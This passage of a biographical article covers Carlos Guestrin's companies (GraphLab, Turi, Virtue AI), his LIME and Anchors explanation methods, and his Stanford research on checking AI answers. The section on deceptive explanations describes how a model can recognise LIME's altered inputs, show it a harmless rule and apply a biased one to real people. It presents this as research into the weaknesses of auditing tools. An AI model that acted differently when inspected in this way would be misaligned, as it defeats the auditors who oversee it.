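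The internet radio service Pandora already used the open-source software to recommend songs, online retailers used it to recommend products, and financial institutions used it to detect fraud. Guestrin said people had downloaded the code tens of thousands of times. He planned to keep supporting the free version and to sell additional tools and services, though he would not say exactly how this would work.

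The company's first commercial product, GraphLab Create, came out in July 2014. According to UW CSE's *CSE startup GraphLab to release GraphLab Create* (2014), it was meant to help engineers and data scientists take a machine learning project from an idea to a working product. It had ready-made modules for making recommendations, analyzing graphs, grouping similar items and predicting numbers. Guestrin told GeekWire that year that his goal was to "democratize machine learning."

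In January 2015, the company changed its name to Dato, because its product now did much more than analyze graphs, and announced a second funding round of $18.5 million. Xconomy's *Dato, Formerly GraphLab, Raises $18.5M for Intelligent Apps* (2015) reported that Vulcan Capital led the round. Opus Capital Ventures and the two earlier investors also took part. The round brought the total raised to $25.25 million.

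Datto, a Connecticut data backup company that had owned its own trademark since at least 2013, complained about the name Dato within weeks of the change. By September 2015 the dispute had reached court. Datto wrote that it saw no way for Dato to keep the name without confusing people, according to court records cited by GeekWire. Dato replied that the companies sold different products and could coexist. In July 2016 Dato changed its name again, to Turi, after the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Fortune (2016) reported that the dispute had forced the change.

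By then Turi sold GraphLab Create alongside products for running models on clusters and serving predictions to other programs. Organizations used them for tasks such as detecting fraud, judging the tone of customers' comments and predicting which customers would leave. Turi's customers included Adobe, according to Siebel Scholars' *Apple Acquires Siebel Scholar Carlos Guestrin's Machine Learning Software Startup* (2016).

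### Apple

On August 5, 2016, GeekWire reported that Apple had bought Turi. Apple confirmed the purchase but did not disclose the terms, and told VentureBeat that "we generally do not discuss our purpose or plans." The widely repeated price of about $200 million, roughly eight times what Turi had raised from investors, comes from GeekWire's unnamed sources. Levy called the sale the biggest of any company from his department.

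Shortly before the sale, Turi gave the department $1 million for a new professorship in artificial intelligence and machine learning. The University of Washington announced the post, named after Guestrin, in February 2017 (*UW CSE announces the Guestrin Endowed Professorship*, 2017). Levy pointed out that Amazon's money had helped bring Guestrin to Washington, and that Turi's money would now help hire someone else.

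The purchase added to Apple's presence in Seattle. Apple had opened an engineering office there after it bought Union Bay Networks, a cloud networking startup, in 2014, but Levy said the office was still small when Apple acquired Turi. Apple later planned to expand to 2,000 employees at a new Seattle campus.

Guestrin joined Apple's machine learning team, where he was a senior director, and kept his chair at the University of Washington. His team's open-source releases included Turi Create, a toolkit for building machine learning models, according to a Stanford University profile. Apple did not announce how it planned to use Turi's technology.

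The date he left Apple is also unclear. In February 2017, the University of Washington still described him as a member of Apple's machine learning team. Stanford, where he became a professor in 2021, lists the Apple job among his previous positions but gives no dates for it.

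## Explainable models and the return to Stanford, 2016 to 2026

While he was still running Turi, Guestrin began to study how people can tell whether to trust a machine learning model. This is hard with XGBoost because its prediction may be the sum of hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to follow. Such a program is called a black-box model because people can see its inputs and outputs but can't tell why it produced a particular output.

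Developers usually judge a model by its accuracy on data held back from training. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) gave an example of how this can mislead them. They trained a model to tell whether messages from internet discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-back messages correctly. But it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host," which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On ordinary web pages about the two subjects, the model was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

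### How LIME works

The three researchers' method is called LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations." It explains one prediction at a time, and it works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs.

LIME first divides the input into parts a person can recognize, such as the words of a message or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many altered copies, each with some parts randomly removed or grayed out, and runs the black-box model on all of them. Finally, it fits a simple model to the results, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. The simple model is a weighted sum of the parts present, and its weights are the explanation.

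Formally, let f be the black-box model, x the input and z an altered copy. Let z′ be a list of ones and zeros that records which parts z still has. LIME looks for the simple model g that minimizes

Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where the sum covers all the altered copies. The closeness weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a measure of distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The term Ω(g) penalizes complexity. In the paper it is zero if g uses at most K parts and infinite otherwise, so a user never has to read more than K weights.

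Suppose a message has two words that matter, "Posting" and "evidence," and the black-box model gives it a 90% probability of being about atheism. A copy missing one word gets half the weight of the original.

| Words present | Black-box probability | Weight | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 | 1 | 0.96 |
| "Posting" only | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| "evidence" only | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

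The best fit gives "Posting" a weight of 0.68 and "evidence" a weight of 0.28. The fit isn't exact, because the two words together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. If all three rows counted equally, the estimate for the full message would be 1.00 instead of 0.96, so weighting the rows by closeness improves the fit where it matters most. A reader who sees 0.68 next to "Posting" knows that something is wrong with the model.

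Finding the best K parts exactly takes too long, so LIME picks them with a standard approximate method and then fits their weights. Using 5,000 altered copies, LIME explained a prediction by a model made of 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception network, which classifies images, took about ten minutes.

The researchers acknowledged two limits. First, the parts may be unable to explain a prediction. If a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, for example, no list of patches can show that. Second, a weighted sum may fit the model badly even close to the input, though LIME can detect this by comparing g with f on the altered copies.

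### Does it help people?

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models that used no more than ten words for any prediction, so they knew which words a correct explanation should include. LIME found over 90% of them. This is good evidence that the method works on simple models, but its explanations of the complicated models that need explaining can't be checked in the same way.

To judge a whole model, a person has to read several explanations, but few people have time to read hundreds. The researchers therefore scored a set of explanations by the total importance of the words that appear in it at least once. This score is submodular, like the coverage of a set of sensors, so the greedy method from Guestrin's earlier work applies with the same 63% guarantee.

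They then recruited people online who had no expertise in machine learning. One task was to choose between the religion model and a version trained on cleaned data. The cleaned version was less accurate on held-back messages (88.6% against 94.0%) but more accurate on web pages (69.0% against 57.3%). Participants who saw explanations from both models generally picked the better one, and they did best when the greedy method had chosen LIME explanations for them. In another task, participants marked words that the original model should ignore. Three people working in succession removed about 200 words on average in a total of just under 11 minutes, and the retrained model was much more accurate on the web pages.

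The best-known experiment concerned huskies and wolves. The researchers deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students answered questions about the model, saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, and answered the questions again.

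| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the sample is small, as the researchers noted. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the improvement. Because the model was bad, the experiment also couldn't show whether explanations help people keep trusting a good one.

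### Unstable and deceptive explanations

LIME's explanations can also vary between runs on the same input, because the altered copies are random. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that the closeness weights made LIME fairly robust to this noise, but they left the question of how many copies it needs to later work. The explanations also depend on σ. If the black-box model behaves differently near the input than farther away, a wider neighborhood can make a word that counts against a prediction appear to count for it.

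Deliberate deception is a more serious problem. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), by Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, including Sameer Singh, one of LIME's three inventors, showed how to deceive both LIME and SHAP, another popular explanation method that relies on altered copies. These copies often look unlike any real case, so a second program can learn to recognize them. A company could then apply a racially biased rule to real people and a harmless rule to the copies, and LIME would describe the harmless rule. The team demonstrated the attack on records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Researchers were still working on defenses in 2025, when *SHLIME* revisited the same experiment.

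In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published another method, Anchors, which explains a prediction with a rule instead of weights. For a film review containing "not bad," LIME might give "not" a positive weight, and a reader could wrongly conclude that "not" is always a good sign. An anchor would be the rule that a review with both "not" and "bad" is positive. The rule counts as an anchor only if the model's prediction stays the same in a high share, such as 95%, of altered copies of the review that satisfy the rule.

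Anchors addresses one weakness of LIME, since a rule makes clear which other cases it covers. It does much less against deception, because it still tests the model on altered copies of an input, and a program that recognizes those copies could mislead it in the same way. Both methods are better suited to developers looking for faults in their own models than to inspectors checking someone else's.

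### Professor and laboratory director

Guestrin returned to Stanford in 2021 and now holds the Fortinet Founders chair in computer science. Stanford lists two regular courses for him in each academic year from 2022–23 to 2025–26, machine learning in the autumn and the ethics of AI in the spring. He is also a senior fellow of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which Stanford set up in 2019 for research, teaching and policy work.

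In March 2022, he gave an online talk for the institute on how people can trust machine learning. The announcement, Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Carlos Ernesto Guestrin* (2022), outlined a framework with three parts. "Clarity" means explaining predictions, as LIME does. "Competence" means testing models as rigorously as other software. "Alignment" means making an AI system's behavior fit the values people want to see in the world, which he said involves human processes as well as algorithms. He discussed trust and values again that year on a Stanford podcast. The write-up of the episode, Stanford Engineering's *Why AI must embody the values of its users*, also mentions his interest in AI for healthcare.

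SAIL announced on February 5, 2025 that Guestrin was its new director (Duong, 2025, *Carlos Guestrin named as new Director of the Stanford AI Lab!*). John McCarthy had founded the laboratory in 1963. Guestrin succeeded Christopher Manning, a language processing specialist who had been director since 2018. Guestrin appears to still hold the post in December 2026. The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025* mentioned his appointment in 2026, and there is no sign that Stanford has named a successor.

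His appointment came with a reorganization. In a February interview, Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), Guestrin said that SAIL would become a center within HAI but would still set its own research and education goals. The official announcement, Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL)* (2025), called it a joint laboratory of HAI and the Computer Science Department. Guestrin did not expect a big change, because more than 40 of SAIL's core faculty already worked with HAI or had received its funding. SAIL would gain access to HAI's resources for communications, events and development. He described his task as supporting students, faculty and staff, especially junior faculty.

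In the same interview, Guestrin described two problems with trust in AI. More people can now build AI applications, he said, but these developers have lacked the foundations to do it in a trustworthy way at large scale. The second problem concerns users. When Guestrin asks ChatGPT about AI, he has a good sense of whether the answer is correct, but when he asks about astrophysics and gets an equally confident answer, he said, "I have no idea what I'm consuming." He did not take a position in the interview on AI regulation or the risk of a catastrophe.

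### Checking AI answers

Some of his group's recent papers address the second problem. One remedy is for an AI system to cite sources so that readers can check its claims, but *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) found that the answers people prefer are harder to check. The researchers compared several kinds of answer, from lists of extracts to text that a language model wrote freely from its sources. From the first kind to the last, perceived usefulness rose by over 200%, while the share of the text that the citations supported fell by more than half. People also took longer to check the freer answers.

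The tradeoff between making answers useful and making their claims easy to check is not always necessary. The public version of Google's Gemini at the time was about as fluent and useful as answers written so that their statements followed from the sources, but its citations supported over 80% less of its text.

*DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Guestrin co-wrote, tests AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. Each system receives the abstract of a research paper and must find sources and write the paper's "related work" section, which summarizes earlier research. The first set had 63 computer science papers published between April and June 2025. The researchers chose recent papers so that the models would be unlikely to have seen the human-written sections in training, and they planned to release new questions every month.

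Seven scores measure how well a report is written, how good its sources are and whether readers can verify it. The two verification scores are citation precision and claim coverage. Citation precision is the share of citations that support at least one claim in their sentence. Claim coverage is the share of sentences for which the sources cited there or in nearby sentences support every claim. If a sentence makes two claims and its only source supports one of them, the citation counts as precise, but the sentence is covered only if a nearby source supports the other claim.

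None of the 14 systems in the comparison had an overall score above 31%. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven scores, so one bad result can lower it sharply. Six scores of 80% and one of 1% would give 43%, while their ordinary average would be 69%. OpenAI's DeepResearch was among the best at finding important facts, but it included only 39.2% of those in the human-written sections and 18.7% of the essential references. It did poorly on verification, where the researchers' own simple system, which uses a language model to filter and rank its sources before writing, scored up to 6.3 times as high.

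A second set of 200 papers, which also covered fields such as physics and economics, supported the main conclusions. Language models do much of the scoring, though the team reported that the models' judgments agreed well with people's. The test also uses a single human-written section as the standard for which facts and references matter, so a good report that took a different approach could lose points. The results cover systems from 2025 and provide little evidence about newer models.

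Users of a commercial service can't see which model is answering them, and a company might quietly substitute a compressed version to save money. *Model Equality Testing* (2024), also from Guestrin's group, presents a statistical way to check for this. An auditor collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could plausibly come from the same source. The test doesn't check whether the answers are true. The researchers released a million answers from five models for others to use in developing such tests.

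### Visual Layer and Virtue AI

Guestrin has co-founded two more companies. One is Visual Layer, which he started with Amir Alush and his former Turi co-founder Danny Bickson. According to the company's *About Visual-Layer*, its software helps customers organize and search large collections of images and video.

The other, Virtue AI, sells tools for making AI systems safer. He co-founded it with three other academics, Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo. In April 2025 the company announced $30 million in funding, led by Walden Catalyst Ventures and Lightspeed Venture Partners. It then had about 20 employees, and its customers included Uber and several leading AI developers, according to Axios' *Virtue AI scores $30M funding to keep AI secure*.

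Virtue AI had three products. The first automatically attacked a customer's AI system to find weaknesses, such as leaking private data or obeying instructions hidden in a document. The second blocked outputs that would break company policies or government rules. The third protected AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. Axios gave the example of Air Canada, whose chatbot told a customer about a discount that didn't exist, which the airline then had to honor.

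MergerLinks' 2025 database entry *Virtue AI* lists Guestrin as the company's chief scientist. An undated copy of his personal page, *Carlos Guestrin*, gives him the same title at Virtue AI and Visual Layer.

In June 2026, Meta hired Li, Song, Koyejo and other members of the Virtue AI team to work on the security of its AI products. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* did not name Guestrin among them. Meta was already a customer, and other companies had also been interested in buying Virtue AI, according to *为什么是 Virtue AI？* on the Chinese technology site Leiphone.

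On October 2, 2026, Meta said it was letting go of the employees it had hired from Virtue AI. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that a spokesman blamed clashing work styles. It is unclear whether Virtue AI is still in business and whether Guestrin still has a role there.
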